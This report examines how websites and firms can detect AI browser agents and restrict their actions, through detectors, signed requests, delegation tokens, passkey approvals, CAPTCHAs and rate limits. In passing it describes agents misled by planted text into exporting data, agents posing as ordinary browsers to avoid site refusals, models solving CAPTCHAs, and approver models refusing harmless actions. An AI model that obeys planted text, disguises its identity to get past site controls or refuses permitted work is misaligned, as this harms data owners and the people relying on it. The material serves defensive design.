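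Detectors of hijacked agents, which look for signs that planted text has taken control, can also fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) scored detectors by how often they ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Detectors trained on a different benchmark scored 0.473 to 0.520 on AgentDojo, while the same methods trained on other AgentDojo tasks scored 0.741 to 0.996. A firm that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own pages before relying on the published accuracy.

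### Cloudflare's free tools

Wang and colleagues also switched on two free tools from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. One lets a site block named AI bots, and the other blocks AI crawlers in general. The tools fully blocked only Manus. The other six agents completed their tasks, although Cloudflare stopped some requests from the vendors of Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent.

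Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. The result shows that a site owner can't rely on these free tools to keep agents out. The test didn't include Cloudflare's paid products. The researchers trained FP-Agent on the same seven agents and the same site, so the test doesn't show that it would do better on the open web.

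### Recognition after three requests

A detector that needs to watch a whole visit may identify the agent too late. In FP-Agent, the score from behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, by which time most of the agents would have finished the task. With browser traits added, the score levelled off after about one minute.

Kang and colleagues studied this problem using agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with the open-source systems AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 30 runs through seven pages of small exercises, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. The researchers compared these runs with visits from 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

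The first version of their paper, from June 2026, reported 97% accuracy when the classifier used every kind of signal. A revised version with newer models reports 100%. But when the classifier had only a visitor's first three requests, F1 was just above 60%. Headers are available from the first request, but behavioural signals take time to accumulate.

The two versions also differ on which signal works best. In the first, the timing of requests over a full visit identified every visitor, and behaviour scored 0.875. In the revised version, behaviour scored perfectly and timing scored 0.852. The perfect timing score in the first version may have been misleading, because Kang and colleagues describe calculating one timing measure from all of an agent's runs together. If the classifier received that measure, every run by the same agent had the same value, which would have revealed which agent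 it was.

Their test was easier than Maria's case in other ways. Four of the six agents declared a browser with no visible window in nearly all their requests, which an agent working in Maria's open browser would have no reason to do. All 30 people used the same researcher's laptop, so that the site would not record their own network addresses. A classifier could therefore recognise people partly by that laptop.

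### Agents missing from the training data

Both FP-Agent and the classifier by Kang and colleagues use a closed set, where every visitor in the test belongs to a category from the training data. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind a browser agent, describes an open set as more realistic because nobody can know every agent they may meet. An open-set classifier can also label a visitor "unknown".

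*CAPTA* (2026) tested a method of identifying models with 20 known models and five unknown ones. At a setting meant to wrongly reject 5% of known models, it detected 89.9% of the unknown ones and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. Rejecting more readily can catch more unknown models, but the method then identifies fewer known ones.

A site that wants to stop agents may mistake a new agent for a person. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors on people and conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three detectors classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of these sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but the researchers think it did so by coincidence, through features such as missing scroll events. When they added agent sessions to the training data, the detectors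 recognised every agent.

This is good evidence that a site should retrain an old bot detector with examples of agents, but weaker evidence about how well the retrained detector would handle other agents, since the study used one model and one automation tool. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that their detector recognised how the tool operates a browser, not anything specific to AI. Their conventional bots were simulated, so the study can't show whether the detector would distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script using the same tool. A firm that forbids agents to export but permits scripts to do so would need to tell the two apart.

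None of these tests covers a session that a person and an agent share. Maria might search for a customer herself, let the agent fill in a form, and then press "export". A detector that labels whole sessions would have to mark this one as human or agent, and neither label would show who pressed the button. Agents that run in their users' browsers probably produce many such sessions.

Wang and colleagues also expect detection to become harder as agents come to behave more like people.

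### People missing from the training data

The human samples are narrow too. FP-Agent's participants were all undergraduates at one university. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from people who solved visual puzzles with a mouse and neither typed nor scrolled. Removing the features tied to typing and scrolling didn't affect how well the researchers recognised agents, but that doesn't make puzzle solvers representative of office staff.

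None of the three studies reports how its detector classified people who use assistive technology, which is the most obvious omission. Someone who dictates an email may enter a whole sentence at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer. Wang and colleagues found both traits in agents, so the false alarm rate for these people, though unknown, could be much higher than average.

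*Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2022), a paper on disability and biometrics, describes how systems that learn from the most common cases treat those cases as normal and may fail to recognise that a disabled person is present. Including more disabled people in the training data should help, but it may also make some agents harder to detect, because the detector could no longer treat pasted text or a still pointer as strong evidence of an agent.

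Some people without disabilities also look unusual, because password managers fill in forms instantly and privacy tools can change what a browser reports about itself. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a bot detector that looks for browser traits that can't occur together on a real device. The detector wrongly flagged a small share of real users, and tests with privacy tools revealed other possible causes of false alarms.

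### How many flagged visitors are people?

One of the measurements that Choudhary and colleagues tried caught every agent, but only by labelling every session as an agent's, which makes it useless as a detector. The more useful measure for a site is the share of flagged visitors that are really agents, which depends on how common agents are as well as on the detector.

Suppose a site has 10,000 sessions, 2% of which come from agents, and its detector catches 99% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 198 of the 200 agent sessions and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about a third of the flagged sessions will be human.

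More generally, if agents make up a share p of sessions, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of people, then the human share of flagged sessions is:

(1 − p)f / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The same detector gives very different results as agents become more common:

| Share of sessions from agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | People among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
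| 0.2% | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| 2% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |

If agents account for 2% of a site's sessions and its operator wants only one flagged visitor in a hundred to be a person, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one person in 4,900. The published tests are far too small to show that a detector meets this limit. The test portion of FP-Agent's data would have included about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of people would produce no false alarms in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. With the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, the same is true of a detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of people. A detector with a perfect score in either study could therefore still wrongly flag hundreds of people on a busy site.

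Some people also trigger more false alarms than others. The 98 people in the example may include an employee who dictates all her text, and the detector could flag her every day while her colleagues never notice a problem.

### Blocking a deletion or logging it

If the records application only adds "probably an agent" to its log, these errors do limited harm. An investigator looking into a missing file can check the marked entries first. A third of the marks may be wrong, but marked entries are still far more likely to involve agents than unmarked ones. But the label should keep the word "probably", because a manager who reads it as a fact might accuse an employee of using a forbidden agent.

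Blocking deletions on the same evidence is much harder to justify. It would stop people whose jobs include deleting records, and they might have no way to prove that they are human. It would also miss two of the 200 agents in the example, and one of them may be about to delete the only copy of something. Deletion can also come early in a visit, before the detector has observed enough behaviour to judge reliably.

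False alarms could make up a smaller share of flagged deletions than of flagged sessions as a whole. If agents request half of all bulk deletions and the detector's error rates stay the same, only 1% of the bulk deletions it flags would come from people. A firm should therefore estimate what share of the visitors who attempt the operation it wants to restrict are agents. This is difficult when agents share their users' logins, but the firm could start with the agents it supplies itself, since it already records their calls.

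*FP-Inconsistent* suggests giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs, instead of blocking them. Agents may be able to solve it, and it can frustrate the people it stops. For deletions, a longer recovery period is a better response when the detector may be wrong. The application could keep all deleted records for two days, keep those from flagged sessions for two weeks, and notify the account's owner. If the detector wrongly flags Maria, she can keep working, and the firm only has to store her deleted records for longer. If it misses an agent, she still has two days to recover the records the agent deleted.

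## Agents that declare and prove their identity

If an agent identifies itself, a site doesn't have to guess from its behaviour, but the site still needs to check the claim. A name in the user-agent string proves little, because any program can send it. Cloudflare explains that network addresses are also unreliable, since several companies may share one and addresses change over time. An agent could share a secret with each site, but that is impractical for one that visits thousands. Signed requests avoid these problems by showing which operator an agent belongs to. Delegation tokens also name the user.

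### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signed requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, base it on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. Suppose an outside vendor runs an agent that visits the records application for Maria:

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, usually a file at a fixed place on its own website.
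2. Before sending a request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts of it. These include the name of the site or the full address of the page, the location of the directory, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The agent adds three headers to the request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers, and the last gives the location of the directory.
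4. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature against the request it received.

The agent computes a signature s = Sign(private key, m), where m is the covered parts, and the site accepts s only if Verify(public key, m, s) is true. Changing any covered part makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new m without the private key.

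Companies such as Cloudflare can check agents' signatures for the sites they protect. A site can also write its own check, but small mistakes break it. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, who wrote their own check for ChatGPT's signatures, warn against including query parameters in the signed path.

The minimum signature is too weak for an operation such as deletion. If it covers only the site's name, it is valid for any operation there until it expires. Someone who copied the signature from a request to view a record could use it in a request to delete one, although they would still need a login with the right to delete. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. They also advise agents that want a narrower signature to include the page and the method, which indicates whether a request reads or changes something. In August 2025, Willison found that the signatures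 of ChatGPT's agent covered both and expired after an hour.

Even those signatures leave out the body of the request, which often holds the contents of a form. If the body contains the number of the record to delete, somebody could reuse the signature with a different number. To prevent this, the agent can sign a digest, a short value computed from the body that changes if the body does. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only read pages. A firm that accepts deletions from agents should require a signed digest and refuse any signature it has already accepted.

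### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named directory signed the covered parts of the request, but not that the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it asks. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its directory and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

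The signature also doesn't identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can direct it. The agent's requests point to OpenAI's directory whether Maria or a stranger gave the instructions. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, since sites could then use the key to track that person.

If the agent is logged in as Maria, the records application can get her name from the login and the vendor's name from the signature. That is enough to enforce "agents may not export" against this agent. But the login and signature don't show whether Maria asked for the export or planted text caused it.

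An unsigned request could come from a person, a script or an agent that doesn't sign. A rule that blocks exports only for requests with an agent's signature would therefore stop agents that identify themselves and let the others through. Signatures work better as a reason to grant access. For instance, a site could let a recognised agent make more requests per minute than an unknown program.

Sites also need a plan for signatures they cannot check. If the vendor's directory is offline, a site without a stored copy of the key can't verify any of that vendor's agents. Meunier and Major recommend treating such requests as unverified, like other unidentified traffic, rather than as forgeries. If an attacker steals the private key, the vendor can remove the matching public key from its directory, but each site may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of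 the public key, which it may keep for a day in the draft's example.

### Which agents sign

OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in its ChatGPT Work product. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, so Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings too. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* named the first outside products that Cloudflare would classify as signed agents: ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

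Other AI visitors rely on older methods. OpenAI tells sites to recognise its search crawler by its name and published IP addresses, and Anthropic publishes the IP addresses of its web fetcher, Claude-User.

So far, signing has helped little with the export rule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser launched without the ability to sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could not reach Maria's export button. An agent in her own browser can reach the button, but signing is harder there. Cloudflare has published a sample browser extension that signs requests, but keeping the private key secret is difficult. A vendor can protect a key on its own servers, whereas anyone who installed an extension could get a key shipped inside it.

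The standard is unfinished and could still change. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, made Meunier and Major's document a working-group draft in September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The group is also considering a different approach, Anonymous Bot Authentication. The group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes each to that proposal and Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major concede that their protocol doesn't suit an agent meant to remain anonymous.

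### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Inside a firm, the login system can show the records application which agent is acting and for whom. It can do this with OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 IETF standard for trading one token for another.

Suppose Maria asks the office assistant to look up a customer. The host program sends the firm's login server two tokens, one showing that Maria has logged in and one identifying the assistant. The server checks whether the assistant may act for Maria. If it may, the server issues a new token for the records application:

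```
{
  "iss": "firm-login-server",
  "aud": "records-application",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" },
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1796461200
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the application that should accept it. `sub`, short for subject, names the user, and `act`, short for actor, names the agent. `scope` lists what the token permits, and `exp` gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the token, so the application can detect any change to it.

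The standard calls this delegation, meaning that the assistant keeps its own identity while it acts for Maria. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria, so the application can't distinguish the assistant from her. Both kinds of token can have the same scope and expiry time, so a firm could choose impersonation and not notice the difference until it tried to write a rule about agents.

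With a delegation token, the application can limit the assistant to operations that satisfy three conditions:

allowed = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ scope

Here ∩ means that an operation must be in all three sets. Maria's rights include exporting the customer list, but the assistant's do not, so the application blocks the export even if someone mistakenly adds it to the token's scope. The assistant can read payroll records for Maria only if she may read them herself.

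The rule depends on the agent's using the right token:

| Who requests the export | Whom the application can identify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Maria | Allowed |
| Assistant with a delegation token | Maria and the assistant | Refused |
| Assistant with an impersonation token | Maria | Allowed by mistake |
| Agent using Maria's browser login | Maria | Allowed by mistake |

A missing `act` field, like a missing signature, therefore doesn't prove that a person is acting. The firm has to stop its agents from obtaining users' own credentials, or the agents will be able to bypass delegation. A delegation token also doesn't show that Maria wanted a particular operation. If planted text causes the assistant to read the wrong record, the token will still correctly name both Maria and the assistant.

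When one agent passes work to another, the token can list earlier agents inside the `act` field. Under the standard, an application should base its decision on the user and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. An investigator can use the list to trace a request, but before issuing the next token, the login server has to decide whether each agent may pass work on.

Delegation tokens are less useful between firms that have no agreement with each other. Without one, a shop has no reason to trust a token from the login server of Maria's employer. Web Bot Auth needs no such agreement, but Meunier and Major leave delegation out of it. In one of their examples, an agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the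 agent authorized the browser to act for it.

### Accounts for agents

The `act` field of a delegation token must contain an identity for the agent. That identity should be separate from any employee's, as AWS advises, and identity products now offer accounts for this purpose. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, keeps agents' identities in the same directory as employees' accounts. It also lets a firm record a human sponsor for each agent. The sponsor can decide what happens to the agent if Maria leaves.

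An agent can use such an account in two ways. For a nightly report that no particular employee requested, it can act under its own name with its own rights. When it works for Maria, it should use a delegation token, because its own account might have access to records she isn't allowed to see. Otherwise the agent could become a confused deputy and give her a payroll file that the application would refuse to show her.

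The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists OAuth as one of several existing standards to consider building on, but the paper sets no requirements, so a firm can't yet use it as a specification.

### When an honest name costs access

Outside the firm, an agent's maker has to consider whether identifying the agent will get it blocked. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often this happens. Cloaking means serving programs and people different pages at the same address. Users have trouble noticing cloaking when an agent reads the page for them, because they see only its answer.

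The researchers fetched each page as the browser Chrome and under 15 other identities, using the same software and network connection. Almost all of these requests differed only in the user-agent string. They made one Chrome visit at the start, one at the end and one at a random point in between, to measure how much the page changed by itself. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits succeeded. Of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026, 4,705 distinct sites gave usable results:

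| Name in the user-agent string | Sites that refused the visitor |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| A research bot that names no company | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

Sites were about as likely to refuse a fake Googlebot as a fake ChatGPT-User, so the refusals were not only a reaction to AI. Many sites already reject visitors that claim to be Google's crawler but connect from an unlisted address. Among less popular sites, refusals of the three agents that fetch pages for users fell to between 7.8% and 10.9%.

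The researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages where sites had refused their imitation, to find out whether the sites objected to Claude or only to an unverified copy of it. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages and declined to open 14% because of the sites' stated wishes. Sites blocked it on 2%. This is good evidence that many sites check a fetcher's claimed identity. However, the researchers identified the real fetcher by its published network address, not by a signature, so the result doesn't test Web Bot Auth. The real fetcher also ran different software from the imitation, which may have contributed to the result.

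Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring an identity has little downside for vendors with their own address ranges and a large one for everyone else. This needs qualifying because they tested an imitation of ChatGPT-User, and a site that turns away an impostor is protecting itself. An independent developer who honestly uses a new name is closer to the research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. That developer is still at a disadvantage, because that refusal rate is about eleven times the one for Firefox.

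Giving its real name probably hurts an agent most when the agent is famous and runs on its user's computer. If ChatGPT's agent ran on Maria's laptop and gave its real name, it would connect from her address rather than OpenAI's, and a site that checks addresses would treat it as an imitation. In a sample of 1,028 sites, 19.3% refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User but accepted the same browser when it called itself Chrome. When a simpler program switched from an AI name to falsely calling itself Chrome, it avoided 61% of its refusals on a university network and 69% on a home connection.

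An agent's maker can't easily predict these refusals from a site's robots.txt, a file that can list the bots the site doesn't want. Of the refusals of user-directed fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them. Two filtering companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, handled traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 0.9% refused the unknown research bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User. Changing a few companies' rules could therefore help honest agents more than persuading thousands of site owners.

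An agent that proves its identity is no longer suspected of impersonation, but sites can more easily refuse it on purpose, which is why Perplexity would not identify its agent to Amazon. A site can also charge an agent it recognises, and 3.9% of the refusals of AI names were requests for payment. Some sites serve a different page instead. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites did this for each AI name, though most of these differences also affected the unknown bot. Only four sites had text written for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. One of them, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored text, which neither people nor the imitation Googlebot received.

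Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI search service should also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. That would help users, but the service would have to identify itself as a browser on some visits, which is the practice that declared identities are meant to replace.

The study covered home pages and a few internal pages but left out logins and shopping carts, so it doesn't show whether a site would let a verified agent buy something or delete a record. Signing will appeal to more vendors if sites give identified agents access that anonymous programs don't get.

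### Testing for a language model

An ordinary script can sign requests with the same key as an agent, so a signature can't show that an AI model chose the action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test for services that allow agents but not scripts. A script can send thousands of junk submissions at almost no cost, whereas running an agent means paying for the model's computation. The test resembles a CAPTCHA, except that the visitor has to show that a language model is taking part.

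The service keeps a private library of story templates and questions. For each visitor, it fills a template with random names and values and computes the answer directly from them. The visitor receives only the finished story and the question. A story might describe the stock and managers of several warehouses, and the question might be which manager has the most printers. A model can work this out by reading, but a simple program would need rules written to fit the wording.

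Xu and Li gave the same 100 challenges, each 591 to 1,090 words long, to eight models and two scripts. The models answered 96.5% correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%, while the scripts answered 4% and 21% correctly. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text in which providers measure use, on each challenge and typically took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds.

A success rate of 21% is too high if a script can keep trying. If its results are independent, the script has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.79¹⁰) of passing at least one of ten challenges. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to 0.9% per attempt, but a model that is right 85% of the time would fail 39% of attempts. Xu and Li suggest removing challenges that simple scripts can solve, which would be a better remedy if it works. But they tested only two scripts, and an attacker who collected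 many challenges could write a better one.

They also tried to recognise agents without a challenge, using records of 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on a shopping task that was not in their training data. The classifiers identified every human visit correctly, but the tests included only 24. Their only errors were confusing scripts with agents, which the method is supposed to separate. As with FP-Agent, the same kinds of agent appeared in training and testing, so the result may not hold for new ones.

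Passing the challenge doesn't prove that a model controls the client afterward. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model to pass once and then run a script. More frequent challenges would make this harder, but they would also slow down legitimate agents. A person could also pass by reading the story or pasting it into a chatbot, so the challenge can't separate agents from people.

The method could still help a service that offers free resources to agents and receives scripted junk. It would be of little use in the records application, where the goal is to stop agents from exporting the customer list. An agent trying to export the list has no reason to take a test that would reveal it is an agent, and an agent that passes may still be following planted instructions.

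## Controls that apply whoever is acting

The records application can set the same conditions for exports by Maria and by an agent, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. It can limit how much any login may read, require a second person to approve the export, or ask Maria to confirm it on a device the agent can't operate. These controls don't enforce a rule that bars only agents from exporting. But such a rule is usually meant to prevent exports that nobody at the firm wanted, and these controls can stop many of those.

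### Limits on amount and rate

Suppose the firm has 40,000 customers, and its staff rarely open more than 150 records in a day. The application could let each login read 200 records a day and require approval for more. A misled agent using Maria's login could then copy only 0.5% of the list in a day. At that rate it could still copy the whole list in 200 working days, so the firm also needs a cap over a longer period, such as 3,000 different customers a quarter.

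A limit also has to count what it is meant to restrict. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that requires a new approval after a total of five actions or $200 within ten minutes. The gateway does not count reads, so a firm that copied this rule would probably not restrict exports at all. The records application should count the records it discloses, whichever page or button discloses them.

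The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks agents and human delegates against the same record of authority. As in the laptop example, it reserves capacity before an action runs, but it applies both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit.

### A second person's consent

The firm can require two people for rare and serious operations. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege: if a lock needs two keys, a single accident or deception can't open it. Zhou and Zhang likewise let a designated reviewer approve an operation instead of the user. For the customer list, the reviewer could be Priya, the manager responsible for customer data.

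Priya's consent adds little if an agent can give it. She may have an assistant in her browser, and the text that misled Maria's assistant could mislead hers too, so she should confirm on a separate device. She also has to know enough about Maria's work to judge the request, or each may assume the other has checked it.

### What a passkey confirmation shows

A login may last for days, so many services check the user again before a sensitive operation. A code sent by email is a poor check if the agent can read the mailbox. A better check is a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys with the private one stored by a phone, computer or hardware security key. W3C's *Web Authentication* defines how websites use passkeys, and its third version became a finished standard in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

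To confirm the export with a passkey:

1. The records application sends Maria's browser a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge and the site's address to the device that holds the private key.
3. Maria touches the device, or unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge, and the application checks the signature with the public key that Maria registered earlier.

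The signature shows that somebody recently touched or unlocked the device. W3C describes the touch test as "yielding a Boolean result", so the application receives only a yes or no. A fingerprint or PIN is stronger evidence, but several people may have enrolled fingerprints on the same device or know its PIN.

Neither gesture shows that Maria understood the request. In W3C's definition, consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", which no sensor can measure. The device also signs the challenge without displaying it, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, so Maria relies on the web page to tell her what she is confirming. If the page asks her to log in again but the challenge belongs to an export, her signature will still be valid. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pressing a button shows that a person agreed, but not to which message.

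A hardware-backed signature may not come from a person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents their own hardware-bound keys, with a named person approving high-risk actions. An application therefore has to record which keys belong to people.

### Tying the approval to an exact description

European payment rules address a similar problem. The code that a payer enters must match one amount and one payee, the payer must see both, and the code stops working if either changes. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, apply this idea to agents. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) adds a custodian, a separate program that holds the user's credentials so that the agent never has them. It works as follows:

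1. The agent proposes an operation, o. The description includes the action, its target and limits, when the approval expires, and how many times the custodian may run it.
2. The custodian issues a random value, r, that works only once.
3. Maria's own device displays o. If she agrees, her passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)).
4. The custodian recomputes β from the description it received and checks the signature. If they match, it runs the operation with the stored credential and gives the agent only the result.

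Here H computes a digest, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that marks β as an approval under this protocol. If the agent changes the destination of the export after Maria has approved it, H(o) changes and her signature no longer matches. Nobody can reuse the signature either, because r has expired. In a test with a simulated passkey device, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to each call, not counting the time a person needs to decide.

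An agent in Maria's browser already has her login cookie and can press "export" directly, so a custodian outside the records application wouldn't stop it. But Yu and colleagues allow the service itself to act as custodian, so the records application could refuse any export without a signed description, whoever requested it.

This protection works only if the description is complete. If the description is "export customers", with no destination, the agent can still choose where the data goes. Maria's device must also display the whole description faithfully, and the custodian must run exactly the operation described. Even then, SUDP will allow a harmful export if Maria approves an accurate description of it.

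The evidence that accurate descriptions improve decisions comes from simulations. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse actions. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when the agent described them, and 98% when trusted software wrote the description from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. In a separate test, a simulated approver always believed the agent's explanation. The trusted description improved its decisions only after the researchers removed that explanation. It therefore seems safer to leave the agent's explanation off Maria's approval screen.

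### Account, presence and choice

A security check may support any of three easily confused claims: that an account belongs to a person, that a person is present, or that a person chose this action. Maria's account belongs to her even when she is asleep and an agent is using it. She may also be at her desk, having just unlocked her phone, while the agent requests an export she knows nothing about.

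| Evidence | The account belongs to a person | A person is present | A person chose this export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login cookie | Yes, if the firm checked who she was when it opened the account | No | No |
| Solved CAPTCHA | No | Weak evidence | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, though the site may not learn who | No | No |
| Touch on a registered hardware key | Only if the firm checked who registered it | Somebody touched the key | No |
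| Passkey signature on a faithfully displayed description | Only if the firm checked who registered it | Somebody unlocked the device | Yes, if that person read and understood it |

### CAPTCHAs

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of ordinary interactive CAPTCHAs. For eight of the ten puzzle types, the researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags were a valid way to solve the puzzle. With that check, Opus's success rate on those types fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model reached 45%.

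Newer models do better. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) consider existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved, so for *TuringSpace* they built 125 harder puzzles about three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around a corner. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them, while people solved 94.1% and took 33 seconds on average. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra solved 83.2% of one set. Training on similar puzzles raised a small open model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%, so new puzzle types may not stay hard for long.

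On a site with 10,000 sessions, 2% of them from agents, one such puzzle per session would stop about 52 of the 200 agents and 578 of the 9,800 people. People would spend about 90 hours in total on the puzzles. Giving a second puzzle to every person and agent that failed would reduce the number stopped to about 34 people and 13 agents, if the attempts were independent.

Even a puzzle that no agent could solve wouldn't protect the customer list, because Maria could solve it when it appeared on her screen and then let the agent continue without knowing what the agent was about to do.

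### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes credentials that let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The credentials are not intended to keep agents out. A holder could use one to vouch for an AI assistant acting on their behalf, and a site could link several agents to the same holder without learning the holder's name.

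This could make limits on amount more effective. If one person opens 50 accounts on a public site, the site could apply a single allowance to all of them. The credential is much less useful to Maria's employer, which already knows she is a person and needs to know whether she chose the export.

The best-known system of this kind, World, checks that each holder is a unique person using biometrics or a national identity document. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, World doesn't aim to prevent delegation, and one of its products links agents' wallets to verified people. Another product asks a verified person to approve an agent's action. However, the agent writes the description that the World app displays, and the resulting proof isn't tied to that description.

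### Exporting all customer records

The firm could combine these controls by letting each login read 200 records a day without extra checks and requiring both Maria and Priya to approve any export of the full list. When an export request arrives from Maria's session, the application would write a description from the request itself: a single export of all 40,000 customer records, with names, email addresses and purchase histories, to the finance folder within the next ten minutes.

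The records application sends this description to both phones. Countersign, a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, shows that ordinary phones can handle this step. Its app displays the request, requires a fingerprint or similar biometric check, and signs with a key that cannot leave the phone. The records application runs the export only if both signatures match the description.

| What happens | Result |
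|---|---|
| Maria presses "export" herself | The export runs after she and Priya approve it |
| Maria asks an agent to export the list | The export runs after she and Priya approve it |
| Planted text makes the agent request the export | Maria can refuse a request she didn't expect, and Priya can refuse if Maria approves by mistake |
| The agent changes the destination after approval | The signatures don't match, so the application refuses |
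| The agent opens the records one at a time | The application stops it after 200 that day |

If the firm must stop agents from exporting even with approval, perhaps because of a contract, it still needs delegation tokens and has to keep agents away from staff logins. Approval also doesn't control what happens to the file after export. An agent that can read the finance folder could copy the list from there, so that folder needs its own restrictions.

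### Delay, lost automation and barriers for disabled people

If Priya is on holiday, nobody can export the list until a deputy approves the export. That delay is easier to justify for an export than for most deletions, because the firm can make deletions reversible by postponing the permanent removal. The daily limit should be high enough that ordinary work rarely triggers a request, because people who see many requests start approving them by habit.

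Requiring approvals causes more trouble for automation. A script that sends the customer list to a mailing service at three in the morning can't wait for two fingerprints. SUDP allows standing grants, so Maria and Priya could approve a month of nightly exports to the same destination in advance. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues offers similar grants, in which the recipients and web addresses are fixed and only capped amounts and short pieces of text can vary. But a careless approval of a grant also covers its later uses. In one simulated attack on an approver who often didn't read requests, offering grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%. Yu and colleagues leave open how much of a burden approvals are in realistic work.

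Some people can't use these checks. The puzzles by Ding and colleagues require sight and precise dragging, and the human scores come from three of the researchers, so they don't show how disabled visitors would do. Countersign also runs on a small hardware wallet, whose user must read its screen and press two buttons. A phone with a screen reader may be easier, but agents can use the same accessibility tools to read other apps and tap their buttons. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore don't accept a tap on an ordinary phone's touchscreen as proof that a person approved. Countersign's biometric check avoids this problem but excludes anyone whose face or fingerprint the phone can't read.

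An emailed code as a fallback would help those employees but would also be easier for agents to get past. Approval in person, which Breckenridge and colleagues accept as a trusted channel, is better. The employee could go through the description with a colleague, who then records the decision. This takes longer, so the firm should try it with the staff who would depend on it before making the new checks compulsory.
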